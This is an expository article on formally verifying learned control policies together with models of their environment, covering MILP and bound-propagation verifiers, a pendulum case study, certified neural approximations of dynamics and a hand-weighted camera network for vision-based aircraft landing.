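# Verifying a learned policy and its environment as one model

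## Why one model for policy and environment, and what a verifier does with it

A policy is a function that maps observations to actions, such as a camera image to a steering angle or a set of measured positions to a turn command. Most policies of interest here are neural networks trained on data or in simulation, so nobody writes down the rules they follow. Tests can show that a policy behaved well in the situations someone tried, while formal verification aims for a mathematical proof that covers every situation in a stated range.

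The environment is everything the policy interacts with. It consists of a sensor, which turns the state of the world into an observation, and the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Write x for the state (position, speed, heading), e for outside conditions that the state does not fix (lighting, sensor noise), P for the sensor, C for the policy, which control engineers call the controller, and D for the dynamics. One step is then

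next state = D(x, C(P(x, e))).

The result becomes the new x, so the policy and environment form a closed loop. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) studies such a loop with bounded sensor noise and a bounded disturbance to the dynamics. Adding the disturbance amounts to giving D one more input.

The system's safety depends on the whole formula, but most work on neural networks has examined C alone. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test problem of that kind, ACAS Xu, in which 45 small networks issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Its ten properties concern the scores the networks give to the possible advisories. The query leaves out how aircraft move and how well they measure each other's position, which also affect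 whether two aircraft that follow the advisories stay apart.

Verifying the closed loop centers on the reachable set, which is the set of all states the system can be in after a given number of steps from any state in a given initial set. If no reachable set up to step T touches the unsafe states, the system is safe for T steps. Computing these sets exactly is intractable for most loops that contain a neural network, so Everett and colleagues compute larger sets that contain them.

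### The question and the possible answers

A neural network verifier takes a function f, a set of inputs and a set of bad outputs, and determines whether f avoids the bad outputs for every input in the set. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and the bad outputs would be the wrong labels. To check a closed loop, one gives the verifier a composed model, which is a single network or constraint system that contains both the policy and a model of the environment. The inputs are states and outside conditions, and the bad outputs are unsafe next states.

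A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (a specific input that leads to a bad output), or no answer. It is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false of the model. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that a complete verifier with a time limit leaves some queries unanswered, just as an incomplete one does.

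### Encoding a network exactly as constraints

In many networks, the only nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes y = max(z, 0). This makes it possible to write the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints over real and integer variables. Good general solvers exist for MILPs.

Suppose z is known to lie between l and h, with l negative and h positive. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and write

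y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 0, the constraints force y = 0 and z ≤ 0. When a = 1, they force y = z and z ≥ 0. So the solutions are exactly the pairs (z, y) with y = max(z, 0). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves the equivalence in both directions and extends it to a whole network by repeating the constraints for each unit. The result holds only if l and h bound z over the whole input set. To check a property, one adds a constraint that the output violates it and runs the solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and a proof that no solution exists proves the property.

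The 0-or-1 variables make the problem hard to solve, because n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Everett (2021) notes in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that the exact problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Good bounds help a great deal. If l is at least 0 or h is at most 0, the unit always behaves the same way over the input set and needs no such variable. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for all valid images instead of the small region being checked, in one experiment on a digit classifier, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. With tight bounds, their verifier handled networks of more than 100,000 ReLUs.

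### Bound propagation, and splitting when the bounds are too loose

The other main technique gives up exactness for speed. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) explains it for control engineers. The verifier represents the function as a computation graph whose nodes are elementary operations such as addition, multiplication, ReLU and sine. It replaces each nonlinear operation with two straight lines, one above it and one below it over the relevant input range. For a ReLU with input z between l and h, the upper line is h·(z − l)/(h − l), and the lower line is α·z for any α between 0 and 1. Starting at the output, the verifier substitutes these lines backwards, node by node, until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the original inputs. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

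As a small example, let the state x lie in [−1, 1], let the sensor be perfect, let the policy choose u = −ReLU(x), and let the next state be x + u. The true range of the next state is [−1, 0]. The upper line for the ReLU is 0.5x + 0.5, so the next state is at least 0.5x − 0.5, which is never below −1. The lower line is αx, so the next state is at most (1 − α)x, which is never above 1 − α. This upper bound falls from 1, which is far too loose, at α = 0 to the exact value of 0 at α = 1, so verifiers search for good values of α.

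In larger networks, even the best available lines may leave a gap between the bound and the true range. Branch and bound closes this gap by dividing the query into cases and bounding each one separately. In the example, the bad choice α = 0 no longer matters once the verifier splits the inputs at zero, because neither case needs an approximation. On [−1, 0] the ReLU outputs zero and the next state is x, and on [0, 1] the ReLU outputs x and the next state is 0. A verifier can also split on whether a particular ReLU inside the network is on or off. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the function is linear, which is why branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks. Splitting never makes a smooth function such as sine linear, but each split shrinks the gap.

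According to Li and colleagues, a verifier usually starts with a quick search for counterexamples, then makes one pass of bound propagation, then runs branch and bound until time runs out, processing tens of thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor. This combination currently leads the field. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN came first in the 2026 competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Second place went to vibecheck, which its makers wrote with an AI coding agent in two months.

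The competition also shows that a program can give wrong results even if its algorithm is sound. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, NeuralSAT had 94, and a new tool named Agate had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verification algorithms implicitly assume real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, so their results can differ very close to the edge of a bad set. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

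Neither technique requires f to be a policy. Several benchmarks in the competition already contain part of an environment. In the cersyve set, each network includes the dynamics, the policy and the safety constraints of a control task, and a verifier can treat it as an ordinary network. In LinearizeNN, an image generator precedes the policy of a taxiing aircraft.

### Why bounding the parts separately is too loose

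An alternative to a composed model is to verify the policy, find the range of its actions, and pass that range to a separate analysis of the dynamics. This is sound and lets each analysis use its own tools, but it often proves too little. For example, suppose x lies in [0, 1], the policy chooses u = −0.5x, and the next state is again x + u.

- Bounded separately, u lies in [−0.5, 0]. Adding that range to [0, 1] puts the next state in [−0.5, 1].
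- Substituted first, the next state is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which lies in [0, 0.5].

The separate analysis allows a state of 0 with an action of −0.5, although the policy takes that action only when the state is 1. If states below −0.1 are unsafe, the separate analysis cannot prove safety, but the joint analysis can. Everett and colleagues make the same objection to earlier methods that applied the most extreme actions at every state.

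The error also grows with time, because each step starts from the loose set computed in the step before. Here the true range halves at every step, while the range from the separate analysis becomes 1.5 times as wide. After ten steps the true range is about 0.001 wide and the computed one about 58, so a system that converges quickly appears to diverge.

Even a joint analysis of each step can lose information between steps. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and two coordinates of the state both equal 0.5x after the first step. Their difference is always zero, but a box that records only the range of each, [0, 0.5], allows any difference from −0.5 to 0.5. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) distinguishes concrete reachability analysis, which computes a new set at each step from the previous set, from symbolic analysis, which treats several steps as one problem. Symbolic analysis gives tighter sets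 but is harder to scale, because the problem grows with every step it includes. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use concrete analysis by default and switch to symbolic analysis when the concrete sets are too loose to give a conclusive result.

### Three ways to put an environment into the model

A verifier can work directly on a policy network, which is already a mathematical object, but somebody has to write a model of the environment, such as a runway, a camera or a gust of wind. The meaning of a proof depends on how that model relates to the real environment.

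An exact encoding computes the same function as the original description, with no error. Linear dynamics are the easy case, because they are simply one more linear layer. Limits on an actuator are nearly as easy. If a motor can only deliver commands between lo and hi, the command it actually delivers is

hi − ReLU(hi − lo − ReLU(u − lo)),

and Everett and colleagues append exactly these layers to the policy. A proof then holds for the environment as the equations describe it, and a counterexample is a genuine run of those equations. The encoding being exact does not make the analysis exact, however: bound propagation has to approximate the two added ReLUs like any others, and can lose some tightness there.

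Many dynamics contain functions that a given verifier cannot encode exactly. An over-approximation, which is a model that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more, can replace them. For example, when x is between 0 and 0.5, sin x lies between x − 0.021 and x, so one can replace it with x − s and let s take any value from 0 to 0.021. If every behaviour of the over-approximation avoids the unsafe states, then every behaviour of the original system does too. But a counterexample may rely on a behaviour that the original system does not have, so Akinwande and colleagues count a failed check as inconclusive and not as evidence that the system is unsafe.

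A surrogate is a trained model that stands in for part of the environment, such as an image generator in place of a camera. It is not guaranteed to cover every real behaviour. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) gives an exact MILP formulation of a ReLU network, where "exact" means that the formulation always returns the network's own output. If the network has learned the dynamics slightly wrong, the constraints reproduce the mistake. Neither a proof nor a counterexample about a surrogate carries over to the real system without a further argument.

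One such argument is a bound on the surrogate's error. If the true next state never differs from the predicted one by more than 0.03, adding a free error term of up to that size makes the surrogate an over-approximation, and a proof that includes the term also holds for the true environment. But the bound has to hold everywhere in the region under study. An error of at most 0.03 on ten thousand test samples is good evidence, but it doesn't cover the states between them. Over several steps, the errors also feed back into the loop.

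All three kinds of model also rest on assumptions about the outside conditions e. A proof for sensor noise of up to 5 centimetres does not cover noise of 6 centimetres, however exact the rest of the model is. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main challenges in verifying autonomous systems. A better solver does not remove this challenge. A composed model may also mix the three kinds, with exact equations for a vehicle's motion and a surrogate for its camera, in which case the proof applies to the real vehicle only as far as the surrogate matches the camera.

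## The pendulum: physics approximated by a neural network

OpenAI Gym, a library of practice environments for learned policies, includes a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The policy receives the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω, and chooses a torque a. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues used this task in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2018) to test NSVerify, a program that writes a policy and its environment as one MILP and checks whether the closed loop can reach a given set of states. They knew of no other tool that verified neural networks in a closed loop.

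Their model has no sensor, so the policy receives the exact state. They note that an extra function from states to observations would lift this restriction. The policy also has no memory.

### Environments that linear constraints can express

Akintunde and colleagues call an environment linearly definable if a finite set of mixed-integer linear constraints expresses its transition function, the rule that gives the next state. This covers piecewise-linear functions, minimum and maximum, absolute values and if-then conditions. Their example is a 1-kilogram cart on a frictionless track of length 10. The state is the position p and velocity u, and the policy applies a force a between −1 and 1 for one second. Let q = p + u + a/2. The next state is

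- (q, u + a) if q lies between 0 and 10,
- (10, 0) if q is above 10,
- (0, 0) if q is below 0.

To encode this, one can add three 0-or-1 variables that sum to 1, each switching on the linear constraints for one case. The translation is slightly inexact because a MILP has no strict inequalities, so at exactly q = 10 the constraints allow the cart either to stop or to keep its speed. This only adds behaviour, so any unsafe state that was reachable before the translation is still reachable in the MILP.

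The pendulum is harder. With the constants filled in, one step of 1/20 second is

new ω = ω + 0.75·sin θ + 0.15·a,

new θ = θ + 0.05·(new ω),

where the environment first clips a to the range from −2 to 2. Clipping is piecewise linear, but sine is not. Akintunde and colleagues therefore train a ReLU network to imitate the nonlinear physics. Such a network has an exact MILP encoding, so the approximated environment is linearly definable. They could have trained one network to imitate the whole environment, but found it easier to train networks only for sine and cosine and to combine the outputs linearly.

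### One copy of the constraints for each step

To check n steps, NSVerify builds a single MILP from these parts:

- constraints that put state 1 in the initial set;
- for each k from 1 to n, a copy of the policy's constraints, which link state k to action k, and a copy of the environment's constraints, which link state k and action k to state k + 1;
- constraints that put state n + 1 in the target set.

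Every copy has the same weights but its own variables. The program has a solution exactly when some initial state leads to the target set in n steps, and the solution lists the states and actions along the way. Because each query checks only step n, ruling out an unsafe state at any time up to step 8 takes eight queries, or added constraints that let the solver choose the step.

Suppose the cart starts at rest at position 0 and the target is the far end of the track. Full force in every step takes it to 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8, so the four-step program has no solution for any policy. In a fifth step the cart can reach 12.5, so whether the five-step program has a solution depends on the policy.

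Like all symbolic analysis, this method loses no information between steps, but the problem to be solved grows with each step. For the pendulum, Akintunde and colleagues report that each step adds about 1,214 constraints and 973 variables, 246 of them binary. The solving times below are ranges over four versions of the same question, measured on a desktop computer.

| Steps | Time covered | Constraints | Binary variables | Solving time |
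|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 1,214 | 246 | 0.06 s |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 2,428 | 492 | 0.16–0.26 s |
| 4 | 0.2 s | 4,856 | 984 | 1.5–2.2 s |
| 6 | 0.3 s | 7,284 | 1,476 | 17–20 s |
| 8 | 0.4 s | 9,712 | 1,968 | 77–150 s |

The program for eight steps is eight times as large as the program for one step and takes more than a thousand times as long to solve. Eight steps cover less than half a second of motion.

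These times are for checking whether the pendulum could still lean at least ε to the right after n steps, if it started with an angle between 0 and π/64 and a velocity between 0 and 0.3. For small n it could. In one run that the solver found for ε = π/100 (about 0.031), the pendulum starts at angle 0.049 and velocity 0.115. The policy applies a torque of −1.54 and then −0.93, which brings the angle to 0.045 and then 0.037. Both torques push the pendulum toward upright, but two steps are too few to bring the angle below ε. For large enough n, the solver proved that no such run exists, and smaller values of ε required more steps.

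Two queries tested whether the policy behaves the same way on the left and right. In each, the pendulum starts leaning between π/16 and π/8 to one side and is already falling that way at a speed between 0.10 and 0.18. The solver checked whether the speed could reach 0.20 after one step. By the equations above, keeping it below 0.20 from the worst starting point takes an opposing torque of about 1.78, close to the limit of 2. The solver proved that the speed always stays below 0.20 on the right side but found a counterexample on the left. Akintunde and colleagues suggest biased training data as a possible cause. However, the starting angle they print for this counterexample lies outside the stated range, so either the range or the counterexample contains an error.

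### How hard the problem is

Akintunde and colleagues prove that reachability for a fixed number of steps is NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. A positive answer is easy to check by running the loop from the right initial state and seeing where it ends. The policy is enough to make the problem hard, even with a trivial environment. A ReLU network can encode a logical formula, and if the environment just copies the action into the state, checking whether the formula can be true becomes a one-step reachability problem. Checking a policy alone is also NP-complete, so adding a linearly definable environment makes each query larger but doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class.

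Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer the question for every system. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* by simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in a piecewise-linear environment. The environment's state consists of four numbers, which represent the machine's internal state, the symbol under its head, the tape to the left of the head, and the tape to the right. The environment stores each side of the tape as the digits of one real number, so the symbols 1, 2, 2 become 0.122. To move the head, it multiplies one of these numbers by ten, divides the other by ten, and transfers a digit. The policy contributes nothing to the computation. A verifier that could always tell whether this loop ever reaches the accepting state could also tell whether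 any program halts, which is impossible. The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits, so it rules out a general method but has little bearing on a particular pendulum.

A question about an unlimited number of steps can sometimes be answered. If every state reachable in n + 1 steps is also reachable in n or fewer, the search has found every reachable state and can stop, but some systems never reach that point.

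Akintunde and colleagues also let the environment choose among several next states, as when a robot may slip. Properties can then combine "in every case" and "in some case", for example that some way to recover remains whatever happens in the next two steps. Such properties are written in computation tree logic (CTL). With a limit on the number of steps, checking them is decidable but probably harder than plain reachability. It is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and their upper bound is coNExpTime, a class that allows exponentially long certificates for negative answers. The upper bound is exponential because a MILP that has to satisfy a condition in all b possible next states needs a copy of the condition for each, and so up to bᵏ copies after k steps. Plain safety doesn't need these copies, because a solver can refute "every run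 stays safe for k steps" by finding one bad run. Checking safety is therefore coNP-complete, as hard as reachability with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

They tested their tool, VenMAS, on a frozen lake, a 3-by-3 grid with two holes where the agent may slide to either side of the direction it chose. Linear constraints express this environment exactly. VenMAS proved that the policy avoids the holes for ten steps, but also that the policy cannot guarantee reaching the goal in a given number of steps. Solving time depended heavily on how the query was written. At eight steps, a single MILP covering all possible slides took 3,476 seconds, while separate MILPs for the different runs took 10 seconds in total. The single MILP was hard to solve because its variable bounds had to be loose enough to cover every possible next position.

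### Policies with memory and properties without a time limit

A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one step to the next, so it can compute a speed from successive positions, which a policy that receives only the current observation cannot do. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to recurrent policies by converting them into feed-forward networks. The action at step n depends on the n observations so far, so the feed-forward network for that step takes all n as inputs and gives the same output as the recurrent one.

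The layout of that network affects the program's size and solving time. One version multiplies every observation by the input weights at the start and carries the results forward until they are used. Another carries the raw observations forward and multiplies each one just before it is used. For a pendulum policy with 16 hidden units, a raw observation is two numbers, while a multiplied one is 16. Carrying the raw observations cut the eight-step program from 11,130 variables to 4,970, and the solving time from between 240 and 693 seconds to about 0.7 seconds.

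Both versions still build a new network for the whole history at every step. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids this by making the hidden state a variable of the MILP, so each step refers to the previous step's hidden state. It also gives a sound method for proving that a recurrent policy stays safe forever, but no experiments.

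Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, allow several policies with memory in one environment, and properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They prove that properties with a time limit are decidable and that properties without one are undecidable in general. For the undecidable part they use methods that succeed on some systems and return "unknown" on others:

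- To refute "the system eventually reaches its goal", the verifier looks for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state before it has reached the goal. The system can go round that loop forever.
- To prove "the system is always safe", it looks for an invariant, a set of safe states that contains all the initial states and that no step can leave.

In one test, a cart had to balance a pole. For each of four limits on the pole's angle, the program took about 12 seconds or less to prove that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced forever. A policy with a single layer of 32 units was much harder to verify. One query took 7,571 seconds, and two others reached the 10,000-second limit.

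Hosseini and colleagues also compared their program with its predecessors on a simulated moon lander whose policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units. The new program runs bound propagation and uses the results to fix many ReLUs as on or off before it calls the MILP solver. For five steps, the 2019 approach took 7,972 to 8,649 seconds, the 2023 encoding 78 to 84, and the new program 50 to 56. At ten steps, the new program was about four times as fast as the 2023 encoding. The 2019 approach timed out from step six onwards.

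The horizon thus grew from a few steps to all future time in favourable cases, but the treatment of physics changed much less. The pole and the lander also involve trigonometric functions, which Hosseini and colleagues replace with piecewise-linear approximations. They call the assumption behind this "insignificant", partly because such approximations can reach any desired precision.

### How far the approximation can drift

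The existence of a precise approximation doesn't guarantee that a given network is precise. For NSVerify, Akintunde and colleagues allow any measure of the error between the trained network and the true environment, such as the average difference over a representative sample. That average can be small even when the error is large in some places, where the network may miss a real danger. A proof therefore holds only for the approximated pendulum.

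The two-step run described earlier gives an idea of the error. After the first torque, the printed velocity is −0.075, while the exact equations give −0.079 from the same starting state. After the second torque, the printed velocity is −0.176, while the exact equations give −0.181 from the printed second state. Rounding in the printed figures can explain a difference of about 0.002, so most of the error probably comes from the network that approximates sine.

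An error of 0.005 can grow because the loop feeds it back into the next step. Suppose the velocity is off by 0.005 in the same direction at every step, near the upright position, and the torques stay the same. After eight steps the angle is off by about 0.011, while the smallest threshold in the experiments was π/500, or about 0.006. A real policy would react to the deviation and might shrink or enlarge it, but an error of this size is too large to ignore when the proof is about thresholds that small.

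A general bound follows in a few lines. Let F be one step of the true closed loop and G one step of the approximated one, both with the same policy. Suppose that

- F(x) and G(x) never differ by more than e, for any state x in the region of interest;
- F has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that one step makes the distance between two states at most L times as large.

Start both loops in the same state, and let dₜ be the distance between them after t steps. If the true loop is at x and the approximated one at y, the distance between F(x) and F(y) is at most L·dₜ, and the distance between F(y) and G(y) is at most e. Hence

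dₜ₊₁ ≤ L·dₜ + e.

Since d₀ = 0, the distance after T steps is at most e·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹), and for L other than 1 this sum equals

e·(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1).

With e = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is 0.11 after 8 steps and 11.6 after 50. If L is 1, the bound grows linearly, as e·T. If L is below 1, each step shrinks old errors and the total error never exceeds e/(1 − L), which is 0.1 for L = 0.9. L depends on both the policy and the physics, so a policy that reacts sharply to small changes in the state can raise L even when the physics is not very sensitive to them.

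This is a worst case, and actual errors may partly cancel, but it explains why an approximation good enough for eight steps may be useless for fifty. The bound also requires e to be the largest error in the region, which an average over samples does not determine.

Counterexamples suffer less from this problem because one can replay them, whereas simulation cannot confirm a proof that covers infinitely many starting states. In the 2019 experiments with recurrent policies, the solver found a run in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the policy applies a torque of −1 three times, and the pendulum ends at angle −0.046 and velocity −0.472. The exact equations with the same torques give −0.0464 and −0.473. The failure is real if the policy also chooses those torques in the true environment, which a single simulation can check.

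### Networks with a certified error

The remedy is to prove a worst-case bound on the approximation and add it to the model. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, do this for dynamics in continuous time, where f(x) gives the rate of change of the state. They train a small ReLU network N and prove that f(x) and N(x) differ by at most ε everywhere in a region. The model for the verifier is then

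rate of change = N(x) + d,

where d can take any value of size up to ε at any moment. Every run of the true system within the region is also a run of this model, because one can choose d at each moment to be the difference between f(x) and N(x). The model is therefore an over-approximation, and a safety proof carries over.

To find such a network, Abate and colleagues alternate between training and checking. They fit N to sample points by gradient descent, and then use dReal, a solver for logical formulas with nonlinear arithmetic, to search the whole region for a point where the error exceeds ε. If dReal finds one, they add that point and others near it to the training data and repeat. If dReal proves that no such point exists, the bound holds.

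Computing the certificate is slow. On six systems with at most three state variables and networks of 10 to 28 neurons, the full procedure took between 19 and 308 seconds, and certification took the largest share of that time. Flow*, an established program that works on the equations directly, took 1.3 seconds on a jet engine model, while the neural method took 215. The neural method did better on models with awkward equations. It verified three that Flow* could not handle, and a fourth on which the error bounds of Flow* blew up. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) adds simpler and smoother kinds of network to the ReLU version.

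Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, made the check much faster. They divide the region into boxes and, in each box, replace f with a linear function plus a proven bound on its error. A neural network verifier can then check whether N stays close enough to f. When the verifier returns a possible violation, they test that point on the true f. If the violation is not real, the box was too coarse, so they split it in two. For networks with three layers of 64 neurons, the method certified all ten test systems, including a spacecraft with seven state variables, in 0.35 to 95 seconds each. dReal finished two of the ten within an hour.

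Large networks are still slow to certify. Mathiesen and colleagues also certified that a network with 67,000 parameters imitates one with 4.2 million to within 0.6, which took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes. The effort matters because a network with a low average error can still exceed the tolerance for some inputs. In another of their tests, a network that predicts 50 future states had a mean squared error of only 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. The tolerance was 0.1, yet the method found 29 places where the network's error exceeded this. It certified the other 99.03% of the region, so a proof could still use the network for runs that stay in the certified part.

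Neither group puts a learned policy in the loop, but adding one takes only a small change. Their method also covers discrete time, where the model is next state = N(x) + d. If N takes the action as a further input, it can replace the environment network in NSVerify, with a new d at every step. The solver then accounts for the growth of the error automatically, and if the error grows too large, the proof fails rather than giving a false guarantee. The error terms add little work for the solver because they add no binary variables, but a network with three layers of 64 ReLUs adds up to 192 per step, compared with 246 in the whole pendulum model. A smaller ε usually requires a larger network, which reduces the number of steps the solver can handle.

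For proofs without a time limit, the certified error need not accumulate. Suppose an invariant has slack, meaning that one step of the approximated loop from anywhere inside it ends inside it and at least e from its edge. If the true step differs by at most e, it also ends inside, and the same argument applies to the next step. The pole-balancing proofs would carry over to the exact equations if someone certified the approximation and found invariants with enough slack.

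For the pendulum, a certificate would have been easy because sine depends on one variable. If straight lines join points on the sine curve spaced 0.1 radians apart, the error is at most 0.1²/8, or 0.00125, by elementary calculus, which changes the velocity by less than 0.001 per step. Functions of several variables are harder to certify, but later MILP tools compute guaranteed bounds for them. These certificates all start from equations, or at least from proven bounds on the true dynamics. With only measurements, one has to assume a bound on the error between the measured points.

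## Aircraft landing: a camera built as a network with hand-set weights

The pendulum's policy received the exact angle and velocity, so its model needed no sensor. A policy that lands an aircraft by camera receives only pixels, so the verifier needs a model that turns the aircraft's state into an image. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, build this model from the camera's geometry instead of training it. They write it as a ReLU network whose weights they calculate by hand, and connect its output to the policy's input. The combined network maps the aircraft's state to its control action, and an ordinary neural network verifier can check it.

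The runway consists of two parallel line segments, its left and right edges, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. The camera produces a 16 by 16 image in which each pixel is 0 or 1. Santa Cruz and Shoukry trained the policy by imitation learning. It has two layers of 128 ReLUs and sets how fast the aircraft's pitch angle changes.

### The division in a pinhole camera

In a pinhole camera, all light passes through a single point. An object X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears in the image at horizontal position f·X/Z, where f is the focal length. The vertical position follows the same rule, and the camera then rounds both to a whole pixel. With f = 1, a runway edge 20 metres to the side appears at 0.02 from 1,000 metres away, at 0.04 from 500 metres and at 0.08 from 250 metres. The graph of position against distance is curved, so a ReLU network, which computes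 a piecewise-linear function, can only approximate it.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the approximation by changing the coordinates. They replace the aircraft's position and pitch with the unrounded image coordinates of the two ends of a runway edge, (p₁, p₂) for the near end and (q₁, q₂) for the far end. This moves the division out of the network and into the conversion from the aircraft's state to these coordinates. They state that the conversion is one-to-one, so a safety property holds in the new coordinates exactly when it holds in the old ones.

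### Drawing a line with ReLUs

The network still has to work out which pixels the line between the two points passes through. For each pixel, it tests whether the line crosses any of the pixel's four sides. Take the side from corner A to corner B. Two segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the line through the other. The sign of

O₁ = p₁(A_y − B_y) + p₂(B_x − A_x) + A_x·B_y − A_y·B_x

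shows on which side of the line through A and B the near end of the runway edge lies, and O₂ is the same expression for the far end. The corners are constants, so both expressions are linear in the new coordinates. For the reverse test, the sign of

O₃ = −p₁A_y + p₂A_x + q₁A_y − q₂A_x + w, with w = p₁q₂ − p₂q₁,

shows on which side of the runway line corner A lies, and O₄ does the same for B. The term w contains products of coordinates, which a ReLU network cannot compute exactly either. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore compute w outside the network and supply it as a fifth coordinate.

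The runway edge crosses the side if O₁ and O₂ have different signs and O₃ and O₄ do too. Three identities turn this condition into ReLUs:

- |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
- |a| + |b| − |a + b| is zero if a and b have the same sign and positive if they have opposite signs. For 3 and 2 it is 0, and for 3 and −2 it is 4.
- min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2, which lets the network combine the results of several comparisons.

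The whole test takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge. At 16 by 16 pixels, it takes 17,408 for one edge and 34,816 for both, while the policy has only 256 ReLUs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels would need 680,000 per edge. But within a small region of the state space, each edge stays well away from most pixels, so many of these ReLUs are always on or always off and need no case split.

### How exact the camera is

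Santa Cruz and Shoukry's network cannot produce the same black-and-white images as the pinhole camera, although they write that the two produce the same images. When the runway line slides off a pixel, the camera's value for that pixel jumps from 1 to 0. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output must pass through the values in between.

The second identity shows where the in-between values come from. It gives 4 for the pair 3 and −2, but 0.02 for 3 and −0.01. A nonzero result means the signs differ, but its size depends on how far the line is from the corner or end point. A final step would have to turn every nonzero result into 1, and no ReLU network can do that exactly.

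There are two ways to approximate the camera closely. The first is to use the ramp min(1, 1000·m), where m is the nonnegative result for a pixel. The ramp equals the camera's value except where m lies between 0 and 0.001, and a verifier could let the pixel take any value from 0 to 1 there. The second is to use a MILP, which could store the sign of each O in a 0-or-1 variable. That variable would be ambiguous only where O is exactly zero, and allowing both values there is a harmless over-approximation.

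Two smaller gaps remain. A line that fits inside one pixel crosses none of its sides, so the network leaves that pixel off, although the pinhole formula turns it on. The fifth coordinate, w, is determined by the others, but a box of inputs lets it vary independently. If p₁, p₂, q₁ and q₂ each lie between 8 and 9, w can lie anywhere from −17 to 17. Most combinations in that box match no position of the aircraft, so a counterexample may be impossible in flight.

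The network still computes the perspective and whether the line crosses a side exactly. A proof about the combined network therefore applies to a policy that receives the network's graded values. Applying the proof to a camera that outputs only 0 and 1 also requires showing that the policy behaves the same on both kinds of values.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, add the missing step in a later version of the camera, which ends with an explicit threshold that makes it exact. They also include sines and products in the computation graph. This camera can draw filled shapes such as a stop sign, and it can move and rotate in all directions. They use it to train a network that estimates the camera's pose from an image, and derive a bound on the estimation error. But the derivation assumes that the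 camera has a finite Lipschitz constant. The threshold violates this assumption, because an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel, and so it undermines the error bound.

### The aircraft's motion in a separate model

The combined network contains the sensor and the policy but no dynamics. The aircraft flies at a constant 25 metres per second, with one control action every 0.1 seconds, and its equations of motion contain the sine and cosine of the pitch angle. Santa Cruz and Shoukry analyse this motion with a finite-state machine:

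1. They divide the space of image coordinates into 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cubes and treat each cube as one state of the machine.
2. For the centre of each cube, they compute where the policy's action takes the aircraft in one step. They add a margin for the other points in the cube and for actions that differ from the one at the centre by up to μ. The machine can move to any cube within this margin.
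3. A logic solver checks whether the machine avoids the unsafe region for 20 steps. They repeat this with larger and larger μ to find the largest value that is still safe.
4. For each cube, a neural network verifier checks that the combined network's action stays within μ of the action at the centre.

The largest safe μ that Santa Cruz and Shoukry found was 1.1 radians per second, and testing each value took 2,000 to 7,000 seconds. The verifier, PeregriNN, then took an average of 76 seconds per cube. They report times for 100 random cubes and for cubes 1 to 500, which is at most 600 of the 4,096. At the same rate, all 4,096 would take about 86 hours. They conclude that the policy is safe, which requires the check to succeed in every cube the aircraft can reach.

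The property is modest, and an aircraft can satisfy it without landing. It requires the aircraft to avoid one combination of position and pitch for twenty steps, which cover two seconds, or 50 metres of flight. The unsafe combination is 800 metres along the runway axis, 200 metres up, with a pitch of 1 radian (57 degrees).

Only the number μ connects the two halves of the analysis. This keeps the equations of motion out of the neural network query, but bounding the parts separately gives looser bounds. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the method as sound but not complete.

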